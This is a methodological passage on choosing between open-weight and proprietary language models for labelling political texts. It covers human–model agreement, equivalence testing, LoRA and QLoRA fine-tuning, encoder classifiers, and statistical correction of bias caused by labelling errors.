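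That is a fair reading for 2025, with three reservations. The classifier learned from several hundred hand-labelled tweets, while the language models saw a few examples at most. The language models were scored on only 200 tweets per question, too few to separate models a few points apart. The prompt may explain much of the weak result on exemplars, since "exemplar" is a technical term that means little without its definition.

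In radiology, the gap was narrower by 2025, with larger open models. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* tested 15 open-weight models and GPT-4o on the clinical history and imaging findings from 1,933 published cases, and counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions. GPT-4o was the most accurate, closely followed by Llama 3 70B. The result was the same on 60 unpublished brain scans from a hospital, so GPT-4o's lead doesn't seem to come from having seen the published cases in training. Suggesting three diagnoses is quite different from giving a report one label from a codebook, so the study is better evidence about the size of the gap than about how well either model would label.

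### When people disagree about the label

All the F1 scores above treat the hand label as correct, although trained people often disagree about a label, as the Benoit experts did.

In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu relabelled the texts of 14 published political science studies with 15 open-weight and proprietary models. In posts about the paper, Yang (2025) reported that the models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with one another, and that larger models did better. Online reading notes titled *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation* report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was between 0.12 and 0.41 with the original labels and between 0.16 and 0.69 for pairs of models. According to the notes, models with at least 12 billion weights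 were more reliable, and switching annotator changed a study's conclusion 37 percent of the time.

Low agreement with the original labels doesn't show that the models were wrong. Some of those labels came from people and others from trained classifiers, which also make mistakes. The original coders may also have shared an understanding of the task that the published description left out.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave people and models the same starting instructions. They chose 14 published studies, took one yes-or-no label from each, and wrote a codebook for it based on the article. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, then labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 models labelled the same texts. Seven of the models were open-weight, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and six were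 proprietary, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

On the seven tasks where the three people agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the people. On the other seven tasks, the people's alpha with one another was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The open models did about as well as the proprietary ones, even though every open model in the test was older than every proprietary one.

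The models also tended to disagree with people on the texts that people disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, the models' labels matched the third person's about 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed about a text, and 66 percent when they disagreed. This probably helps explain why a better model gains so little on many labelling tasks. Once a model handles the clear texts, most of the remaining texts have no settled answer for a better model to find.

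A clearer codebook can improve labelling where a better model doesn't. For one study, on whether officials were discussing a foreign adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added explicit rules about what to include and how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with them. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models got worse with the longer instructions. In management research, Cheng and colleagues compared first-draft guidelines with repeatedly revised ones on six tasks, and revision raised the kappa between models and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. Improvements of that size would be much larger than the difference between Claude and Gemma in Hilbig's table, and researchers can get them with either kind of model, provided an open model isn't too small to follow the longer text.

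Nakamura and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for the open models than it may look. Their coders had no training or practice round, so the human standard was lower than a well-run coding team would set. Nakamura and colleagues also tested only yes-or-no labels, where Hilbig found almost no gap. Agreement among people doesn't always predict how well models will do. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' assistants agreed well on exemplars (0.84), but the language models did poorly on them.

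For whole manifestos, the choice of model may matter less than it does for sentences. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) describes using language models to place parties on six policy dimensions, such as immigration and the environment. The estimates typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys, about as well as two separate expert surveys would agree. They stayed consistent when the researchers switched to the open-weight models DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. This matches the Benoit study, where experts' disagreements about single sentences mattered much less for whole manifestos. However, a correlation across parties can hide errors that all the models share or that affect only one party.

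### Testing an open-weight backup

Scores from other people's tasks can only help the political scientist make a shortlist. If she chooses a proprietary model and wants an open-weight backup for when it is retired, she has to show that the backup labels her own sentences well enough.

Cheng and colleagues, in the April 2026 revision of their paper, propose a regression-based test of whether the best proprietary model does significantly better than an open-weight one against the same human labels. They applied the test to nine classification tasks from management research. For every task on which a proprietary model came first, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference from it. They take such a result to mean that researchers can reproduce the task with open models.

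The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Cheng and colleagues say that 100 to 200 documents are typically enough to assess annotation quality. As an invented example, suppose the political scientist runs both models on her 200 hand-labelled sentences and gets these results.

| | Open model right | Open model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
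| Proprietary model right | 156 | 14 | 170 |
| Proprietary model wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The proprietary model is right on 85 percent of the sentences and the open model on 83 percent. The gap, *d*, is 2 points. Only the 24 sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong contribute to it, and these make up a share *q* of 12 percent. With *n* sentences, the 95 percent interval for the gap is

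$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}} = 0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.0004}{200}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.048$$

The open model could be almost 7 percentage points less accurate than the proprietary one or almost 3 points more accurate. The difference is not statistically significant, but a test on 200 sentences would usually miss a small gap. If the open model were truly 3 points worse, and only one of the two models were correct on the same 12 percent of sentences, the test would detect the gap less than a quarter of the time.

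Testing several open models makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly appear to be as good as the proprietary model. Suppose a researcher tests five, each truly 5 points worse than the proprietary model and each with a 46 percent chance of passing as "not detectably different". If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 95 percent. The real chance is somewhat lower because all five are tested on the same 200 sentences, but finding one open model that passes is still weak evidence that it is as good.

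An equivalence test requires evidence that the gap between two models is small. A researcher first decides how large a gap she could tolerate, perhaps 2 points in either direction, and calls the models equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval for the gap lies inside those limits. (The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.) With 200 sentences, the interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate, so she could never pass. She would need about 800 sentences to pass even with an observed gap of zero, and about 2,600 to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the models truly are equal.

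She can run both models on 2,600 randomly chosen sentences and hand-label only those on which they differ, about 310 if they still disagree on 12 percent. When both models give a sentence the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the sentence adds nothing to the gap in accuracy. The coders shouldn't know which model gave which label. This method doesn't work for F1, which also depends on how many of the shared labels are correct.

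Nakamura and colleagues report evidence that the sentences on which models differ are the hardest for people to code. Careless coding of these sentences would make the models look more alike than they are, because a coder who guesses will favour each model about equally often, so at least two people should code each sentence.

Even a backup model that passes would not reproduce her labels. In the invented table, the two models are almost equally accurate but label 24 of 200 sentences differently. At that rate, switching models would change about 12,000 of her 100,000 labels, compared with the roughly 4,600 that might change if she moved one model to another type of GPU. The changes could also favour one party, as in the earlier example of a version switch. She would do well to label the whole corpus with both models while the proprietary one is still available, and compare the two values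 of β. If they agree, her finding is robust to the change of model.

### Newer models

General benchmarks suggest that the best open-weight models are months behind the best proprietary ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of overall capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The post that discusses DeepSeek V4 Pro compares models on 17 benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The difference may arise because public questions end up in training data, the risk described earlier for the Benoit sentences.

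These estimates are for the strongest open models, most of which need a server. Even the models that Hilbig could fit on his laptop came within a few hundredths of the proprietary ones on labelling. A lag of some months may matter a good deal for research mathematics but very little for simple labelling, such as deciding whether a sentence is about tax. It is more likely to affect labelling that uses a long codebook with many labels.

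Because open models lag proprietary ones by months, a current open model may be better than the proprietary model used in an older paper. Someone repeating a 2023 study that used GPT-4 can probably find an open-weight model that labels at least as well, though it will not make the same mistakes.

Published annotation tests lag behind model releases. The newest proprietary model in both Hilbig's study and Nakamura and colleagues' study is GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The newest open model in Nakamura and colleagues' study is GPT-OSS-20B, released in August 2025. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. Suzuki measured how often those models change their labels between identical runs, but not how often the labels are right. A researcher choosing between GPT-6 and a current open model for a 20-category codebook would have to run the comparison herself.

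## Fine-tuning open models on hand-labelled examples

The open models in Hilbig's test worked from written instructions alone. A researcher who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by training the model further on texts that people have already labelled. Fine-tuning can make a small open model perform as well as a much larger proprietary one that works from a prompt, but it usually takes several hundred more hand labels than checking a prompted model does.

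During training, the software gives the model a labelled sentence, reads off the probability the model assigns to the coders' label and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. For the vague promise to back hard-working families, the model gave "neutral" a probability of 0.43 and "right" 0.52. If the coders chose "neutral", the error that training tries to reduce is −ln 0.43, or 0.84. Raising that probability to 0.60 would cut the error to 0.51. Over several hundred sentences, the model learns to separate "neutral" from "right" more as the coders do, including distinctions they may find hard to put into a codebook, but it also learns their mistakes.

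### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes a lot of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure at more than 780 gigabytes for a model with 65 billion weights, or about 12 bytes per weight. The weight itself takes up only two bytes at 16-bit precision. Most of the rest holds the records that training keeps for each weight.

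Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the model's original weight matrices fixed and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the matrices and *x* is the list of numbers it multiplies, the adapted model computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*. The rank *r* sets their size, and α is a constant that scales their effect. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and *r* is 16. Then *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so their product has the same shape as *W*, but far fewer numbers need training:

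$$W:\ 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad A \text{ and } B:\ 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$$

That is under 0.8 percent of the numbers in *W*. The saving limits the changes that training can make, as a tiny example with rank 1 shows:

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.6 \\ -0.1 & 0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

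In a rank-1 change to a three-by-three table of weights, six numbers determine all nine changes, but every row of changes is a multiple of the same row. At rank 16, each row can be a different mix of 16 shared rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task needs only a simple change of this kind, and their results support the idea. RoBERTa, an encoder, averaged 87.2 on a set of standard language tests when they trained 0.3 million numbers, compared with 86.4 in earlier published work that trained all 125 million of the model's weights.

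QLoRA combines the adapter with quantization. The software stores the fixed weights at 4 bits, converts them to 16 bits to multiply by them, and keeps *A* and *B* at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. For a 7-billion-weight model, the 4-bit base takes about 5 gigabytes and a typical adapter takes 26 megabytes.

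The political scientist could easily deposit the 26-megabyte adapter alongside her sentences and codebook. An adapter only works properly with the base model it was trained on, so she would have to archive that too, in the same quantized form. She should keep the adapter and not just the training script, because repeating the training on another type of GPU could produce a slightly different adapter.

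### The early comparison with ChatGPT and crowd workers

*Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) reports the best-known early test. It covered 11 tasks on tweets and news articles, such as deciding whether a text was about content moderation and whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution. Trained political science students supplied the reference labels.

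With prompts alone, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat crowd workers on all 11 tasks. The best open model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, beat crowd workers on nine tasks and GPT-3.5 on five. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reliably help, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved on six tasks and got worse on five.

Fine-tuning helped more consistently. Training on 50 labelled texts raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy by 15.7 percent, and 100 texts raised it by 19.1 percent. The gains for FLAN-T5 XL, a small open model from Google, were 7.7 and 12.4 percent. Once fine-tuned, FLAN-T5 XL matched or beat an unmodified GPT-3.5 on every task but one. The first Llama model got worse on some tasks when trained on few examples, but recovered at around 250. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore recommend 50 training labels for GPT-3.5 and 250 for an open model.

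No open model matched the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, but the way the open models were trained may explain part of the gap. Adapters were attached only to the query and value matrices, which was then standard practice. Dettmers and colleagues found that this fell short of full fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and that matching it required adapters on all the main matrices. They tested this by training a chatbot, so the result may not apply to labelling.

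The accuracy figures are also somewhat too high for every model, because Alizadeh and colleagues scored only the texts on which both human annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Some test sets contained as few as 100 texts.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Researchers can fine-tune some proprietary models by uploading labelled examples to the provider, which trains and runs the model. Alizadeh and colleagues paid OpenAI about $1.20 per 100 examples and got their best results this way. In the German survey study, GPT-4o fine-tuned on about 4,000 coded answers also beat every other method.

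A researcher who fine-tunes a model through OpenAI can't download it, and OpenAI runs the model only until it withdraws the base model. The retirement of GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore makes the most accurate models in Alizadeh and colleagues' study unavailable, but anyone can still download FLAN-T5 XL and train it on the same labels.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used the service before. Existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum. Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, lists 31 March 2027 as the date its customers' tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working. For GPT-4.1, it plans to end training when it retires the base model and to run the tuned versions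 for one more year.

A researcher who loses a tuned model this way still has her hand labels and can use them to train an open model. This makes the loss less serious than losing a model whose prompt she spent weeks adjusting, although the new model won't reproduce the old labels exactly.

### A small tuned model against GPT-4

In *Rethinking Scale*, Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024) tested fine-tuning on a harder task, sorting questions from the European Parliament into the 19 policy areas of the Comparative Agendas Project. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 1,272 labelled questions.

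| Model and method | Accuracy | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompt only | 37.0% | 424 |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 36.6% | 1,964 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 74.8% | 424 |
| GPT-4, 20 prompts per question | 75.8% | 1,964 |

Fine-tuning doubled the small model's accuracy, and a better way of prompting doubled GPT-4's. The new prompts asked GPT-4 about each policy area separately, then had it choose among the areas it had picked. The two improved results differ by one point, well within the margin of error for 424 questions, which is about four points either way. However, labelling all 174,161 questions in the dataset with GPT-4's 20-prompt method would take about 3.5 million requests, while the tuned model needs one pass per question.

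More training data didn't raise accuracy on this task. With 1,962 examples, the tuned model scored above 80 percent on the questions it had trained on but only 74.2 percent on new ones. It was probably close to the highest accuracy possible on this task, because trained coders reached a kappa of only 0.66 with one another on a sample of these questions. Many more labels did help in another test by Carammia and colleagues, which sorted datasets in a Harvard archive by subject. The share of datasets for which the tuned model named at least one correct subject rose from 84.8 percent with 5,000 examples to 94.6 percent with 76,110.

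The reference labels deserve some caution. In Carammia and colleagues' workflow, language models propose labels and people reject the wrong ones, which is quicker than labelling from scratch. But a reviewer may accept a borderline label that she wouldn't have chosen herself. That would inflate the scores of both GPT-4, which proposed labels for the parliamentary questions, and any model trained on the resulting labels.

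The size of the gain is probably also specific to the models of 2024. In a test on tweets, Carammia and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved newer Llama models less than older ones, which had been pretrained on far less text. A researcher starting from Gemma 4 has less to gain than one starting from a model that scored 37 percent.

### Encoder classifiers

Fine-tuned encoder classifiers such as RoBERTa are often the most accurate open option. They are small enough to train in full on one modest GPU, and they give the same labels each time in a fixed environment. McLaren and colleagues tested only generative models, but concede that fine-tuned encoders outperform these models on many annotation tasks, including some of the four in their study.

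In the newest study, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared RoBERTa with the five best prompted models on each of three tasks. The prompted models included open ones, such as Gemma 4 and Llama, and proprietary ones from the GPT-5.5 series. When judging whether tweets by members of the US Congress were civil, RoBERTa correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five prompted models mislabelled. When judging whether news articles conveyed a political threat, RoBERTa missed 26 percent of the articles that did, while the best prompted model missed 54 percent. The best prompted models did about as well as RoBERTa at classifying the tone of political advertisements.

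RoBERTa had a large advantage in these tests because it was trained on the coders' own labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled texts into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. For the roughly 2,900 tweets, that meant about 2,600 training examples each time, while the prompted models were given a handful or none. Based on this comparison, researchers who already have a few thousand labels should often use them for training, but it is weaker evidence of which kind of model would do better with the same information.

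Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that prompted generative models generally need QLoRA fine-tuning to approach or beat an encoder, and that how much it helps varies by task. McLaren and colleagues cite work by Halterman and Keith in which smaller open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, had trouble following a codebook until the researchers fine-tuned them.

Encoders do worst on rare categories. In the threat task, 120 articles were labelled "unclear", and RoBERTa missed 82 percent of them, compared with 52 percent for the best prompted model. Some of those misses may be due to the category's vague definition. But Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, found a similar weakness in clearly defined categories. He trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 149 million weights, on 170,623 terrorist incidents and tested it on later ones. It did very well on bombings, with an F1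 of 0.95, and badly on hijackings, even though the training data contained 613 hijackings and he made each one count 136 times as much as a bombing. ConfliBERT, an encoder that other researchers had pretrained on texts about armed conflict, was better overall (79.3 percent accuracy versus 75.5), but it also struggled with the rare types.

Encoder scores can be misleading when they come from a single split of the data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that RoBERTa may score 0.81 on one part and 0.90 on another. They recommend repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times and reporting the average and spread.

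### How many hand labels each route needs

The table gives the number of hand labels used for training. Every route also needs separate labels for testing, and the 100 to 300 that Hilbig suggests are a sensible minimum.

| Route | Training labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None, or a few examples | Hilbig and many others |
| Fine-tuning a proprietary model | 50 to 100 | GPT-3.5 in Alizadeh and colleagues |
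| Fine-tuning an open generative model | About 250 for simple schemes, over 1,000 for 19 categories | Alizadeh and colleagues; Carammia and colleagues |
| Training an encoder classifier | 800 to 1,000 | Ncib; Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues |

These figures are rough guides, and the lowest is the least reliable. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o mini to judge whether news articles lean left, centre or right. The model's macro F1 was 51.9 before training, 33.4 after training on 150 articles and 25.0 after 300. Giving every article the same label would score about 17 if the three labels were equally common, so the tuned model may have started to favour one label. Judging the slant of a whole article is much harder than judging whether a tweet is on topic, and a small training set may teach the model little beyond which labels are common.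 Anyone who fine-tunes on a few hundred texts should compare the result with the untuned model.

Encoders can work with fewer labels if they have already learned a related task. According to McLaren and colleagues, Laurer and co-authors fine-tuned encoders that could already judge whether one statement follows from another. With as few as 500 examples, these encoders matched older classifiers trained on ten times as many.

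Prompting is the better choice when a researcher has few labels and no money for more, or when her codebook is still changing, because fine-tuning would require relabelling the training set after every revision. It also suits rare categories. Hijackings make up about 0.4 percent of the incidents in Meher's data, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four, and no model can learn much from four examples. A prompted model can at least work from the definition. The researcher can also search for extra examples of a rare category to train on, but her test sample has to stay random.

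The political scientist has 200 hand-labelled sentences and a yes-or-no question, so she should begin with a prompt. If the F1 of 0.73 falls short of her target, she needn't hire coders next, because Benoit and colleagues have already published codes for 18,263 manifesto sentences, more than enough to train an encoder or an adapter. Like Meher, she should train on earlier years and test on later ones, because a random split would hide any loss of accuracy as political language changes. She could train on the elections from 1987 to 2005, test on 2010, and then check the model against her own 200 sentences before labelling the rest.

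## From labelling errors to wrong research findings

A model that scores well on the political scientist's 200 hand-labelled sentences can still give her a wrong estimate of β. The score depends only on how many labels are wrong, but the estimate also depends on whether the errors are more common for one party than the other. The risk is about the same for open-weight and proprietary models of similar quality. Researchers can remove the bias with a random sample of hand labels. After this correction, using a slightly weaker model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect.

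### How an accurate model creates a false difference

In an invented example, she labels 5,000 sentences from each party, and 30 percent of each party's sentences are truly right-wing, so the correct β is zero. The model correctly labels 80 percent of each party's right-wing sentences. It also mislabels some other sentences as right-wing, more often for the Conservatives, perhaps because the party's name affects its labels.

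| | Labour sentences | Conservative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right-wing | 30% | 30% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Other sentences wrongly labelled right-wing | 5% | 12% |
| All sentences labelled right-wing | 27.5% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 85.6% |

The measured gap is 4.9 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.324 \times 0.676}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.009$$

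The estimated β is 0.23. The gap is more than five standard errors wide, so a significance test would show a clear difference between the parties, even though about 88 percent of the labels are correct.

Labelling more sentences makes the false finding look more certain, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 500 sentences per party, the same gap would be only 1.7 standard errors wide, and she would probably report no difference. With 50,000 per party, it would be 17 standard errors wide. Cheap labels add to the problem by making such large studies possible.

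She would probably not notice the problem, because her 200 validation sentences are too few to compare the model's errors on the two parties. She would need about 350 hand-labelled sentences per party to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference.

According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), if labelling errors correlate with a variable in the regression, the estimate doesn't converge to the true value as the sample grows, however small the average error is.

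If the model's error rates are the same for both parties, its errors shrink real differences between them. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, that difference is 0.75. If 30 percent of Conservative and 25 percent of Labour sentences were right-wing, the model would measure a gap of 3.75 points instead of 5. With 1,000 sentences per party, the gap would be 2.5 standard errors with hand labels but 1.9 with the model's labels, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

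### How often models lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a finding. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including the Benoit sentences, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that tweets mentioning Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the hand labels and with each set of model labels.

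They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the hand labels did not (a false positive), did not show one that the hand labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk in the table gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

| Model | Weights | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
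|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open | 31.5% | 26.3% | 32.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 33.1% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 33.2% | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Open | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
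| Random labels | – | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The best open models were within half a percentage point of GPT-4o, and Gemma 3 27B was practically tied with GPT-4o mini. In Baumann and colleagues' regression predicting wrong conclusions, the choice of labelling model accounted for only 2.5 percent of the explained variance, compared with 7.7 percent for F1 and 20.8 percent for the task. I see no sign in these results that open and proprietary models of similar accuracy differ in risk. However, Baumann and colleagues included only two proprietary models in the comparison, both from OpenAI and from 2024. They also ran the open models at full precision, which a researcher with a laptop usually can't do.

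A model's size mattered much more than whether its weights were open, but mainly for how many real differences it missed. The 1-billion-weight Llama model missed almost twice as many as the 70-billion-weight version but had the same false positive rate. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any model, so most false positives probably come from errors that correlate with the groups being compared, like the Conservative errors in the invented example.

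High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task using schoolchildren's essays, some models reached an F1 of 0.93 but still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. The average risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect with the right sign, its estimate of the effect's size was within 10 percent of the hand-label estimate only 2.7 percent of the time.

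The 31 percent figure depends on how Baumann and colleagues built the test. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from hand labels. Two teams of human coders would also disagree about some effects close to the significance threshold, where the risk rose towards 70 percent. About half of the hypotheses split texts by keyword, by length or at random. A model may react to the keyword that defines a group, which would raise the false positive rate, while a random split would lower it. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so a real corpus is probably harder to label than theirs.

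*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns that models with similar headline performance can disagree in ways that affect scientific conclusions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B were each wrong on about 31 percent of hypotheses, but not necessarily the same ones. Replacing a retired proprietary model with an equally accurate open one may therefore change a finding, even though the risk of a wrong finding stays about the same.

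### Choosing a model to get a result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several models and prompts and report the combination that produces it. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, hide 98.1 percent of the real differences, and reverse 68.3 percent of them. Using only the seven best models, a choice a referee would have no reason to question, they could still produce a false positive for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference and hide 68.1 percent of the real differences.

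Prompt wording alone can change a model's accuracy considerably. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they call for. At temperature zero, accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 across the prompts for GPT-4o mini and from 0.392 to 0.756 for Llama 3.1 8B. The spread was much smaller on a fact-checking task. Taking a majority vote over ten prompts cut the variation by about 90 percent but required ten times as many model calls.

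One wording of a prompt can change a particular result even though Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choices explained less than 1 percent of the variance. They measured whether a type of prompt, such as a detailed one or one with examples, predicts errors on average across thousands of hypotheses. A researcher can select for a result without intending to if she stops rewording her prompt when the results start to look sensible.

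Baumann and colleagues call manipulation of this kind nearly undetectable afterwards. Rerunning the published prompt doesn't expose it, because a manipulated result reproduces as well as an honest one. But if the study used an archived open-weight model, a critic can run 20 other reasonable prompts through the same model. If the published β is 0.5 and the other prompts give values between −0.1 and 0.2, the finding isn't robust to changes in the prompt's wording, though the researchers may have arrived at their prompt innocently.

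Nobody can run this test on a retired proprietary model. Even an archived model doesn't show which other models the researchers tried and dropped. A critic can partly address this by running other open-weight models, and 16 of the 18 models in Baumann and colleagues' study are open-weight. Committing to a model and prompt in advance, which a later section covers, is a better safeguard.

### Correcting the estimate with hand labels

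Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, warn that using a model's labels directly in a statistical analysis leads to substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals, even when 80 to 90 percent of the labels are right. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, starts with a random sample of the texts that people label by hand. It then replaces every label in the corpus with

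$$\tilde{Y} = \hat{Y} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat{Y})$$

Here *Ŷ* is the model's label and *Y* is the hand label. *R* is 1 if the text is in the hand-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the sampling procedure picks that text. If the political scientist draws 500 of her 10,000 sentences at random, π is 0.05 and 1/π is 20.

| Model's label | Hand label | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
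| 1 | None | 1 |
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 20 = −19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

The corrected values of −19 and 20 make sense only in totals, where each error she finds stands for about 20 similar errors in the sentences nobody checked. In the example, the model labelled 1,620 of the 5,000 Conservative sentences right-wing. Her sample would contain about 250 Conservative sentences, with about 21 false positives and 15 missed right-wing sentences. The corrected total is 1,620 − 20 × 21 + 20 × 15 = 1,500, or 30 percent. The same calculation raises the Labour total from 1,375 to 1,500, so the false difference disappears. In practice the counts would vary from sample to sample, so the corrected shares would only be near 30 percent.

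The correction makes no assumption about the model's errors. *R* equals 1 with probability π, so *R*/π averages 1 over all the samples she might have drawn, and *Ỹ* therefore averages *Y*. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or biased against a single party, and it applies equally to proprietary models with hidden prompts and to labels saved from a model that no longer exists.

It does require her to know π for every sentence, and no π can be zero. If she checked only the 1,000 sentences the model was least sure about, she would improve those labels but have no basis for correcting the rest, which had no chance of selection. She can sample doubtful sentences more heavily if she records each sentence's π, but Baumann and colleagues found that this made only a minor difference.

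She can then run a linear regression of *Ỹ* on party, and the coefficient is the gap between the parties' shares. An ordinary logistic regression can't take outcome values such as −19. Fang and colleagues point readers to software for these corrections, including the R package dsl.

### What a weaker model costs after correction

A less accurate model leaves more errors for the hand-labelled sample to correct, and those corrections add noise. Rearranging the formula shows how much:

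$$\tilde{Y} = Y + \left(\frac{R}{\pi}-1\right)(Y-\hat{Y})$$

The term in the first bracket has a mean of zero and a variance of (1 − π)/π. The variance of the corrected value for one text is therefore

$$\text{Var}(Y) + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,E\big[(Y-\hat{Y})^2\big]$$

When both labels are 0 or 1, the last part is the model's error rate. With 10,000 texts, 500 hand labels and a true rate of 30 percent, Var(*Y*) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and (1 − π)/π is 19. If the model's error rate is 10 percent, the variance per text is 0.21 + 19 × 0.10 = 2.11, and the standard error of the estimated share is √(2.11/10,000) = 0.0145.

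| Source of labels | Standard error | Hand labels that would give the same precision alone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hand labels and a model that errs on 5% of texts | 0.0108 | 1,810 |
| 500 hand labels and a model that errs on 10% | 0.0145 | 995 |
| 500 hand labels and a model that errs on 12% | 0.0158 | 843 |
| 500 hand labels and a model that errs on 20% | 0.0200 | 524 |
| 500 hand labels only | 0.0205 | 500 |
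| 500 hand labels and a model that errs on 25% | 0.0223 | 423 |

Suppose a proprietary model errs on 10 percent of these texts and an open one on 12 percent. Using the open model raises the standard error from 0.0145 to 0.0158, and about 94 more hand labels would bring it back down. In Hilbig's tests, the best laptop model was 0.7 points less accurate than the best proprietary one, and offsetting a gap of that size here would take about 33 more hand labels. The correction makes the estimate unbiased with either model, but without it the more accurate model could easily give the more biased estimate.

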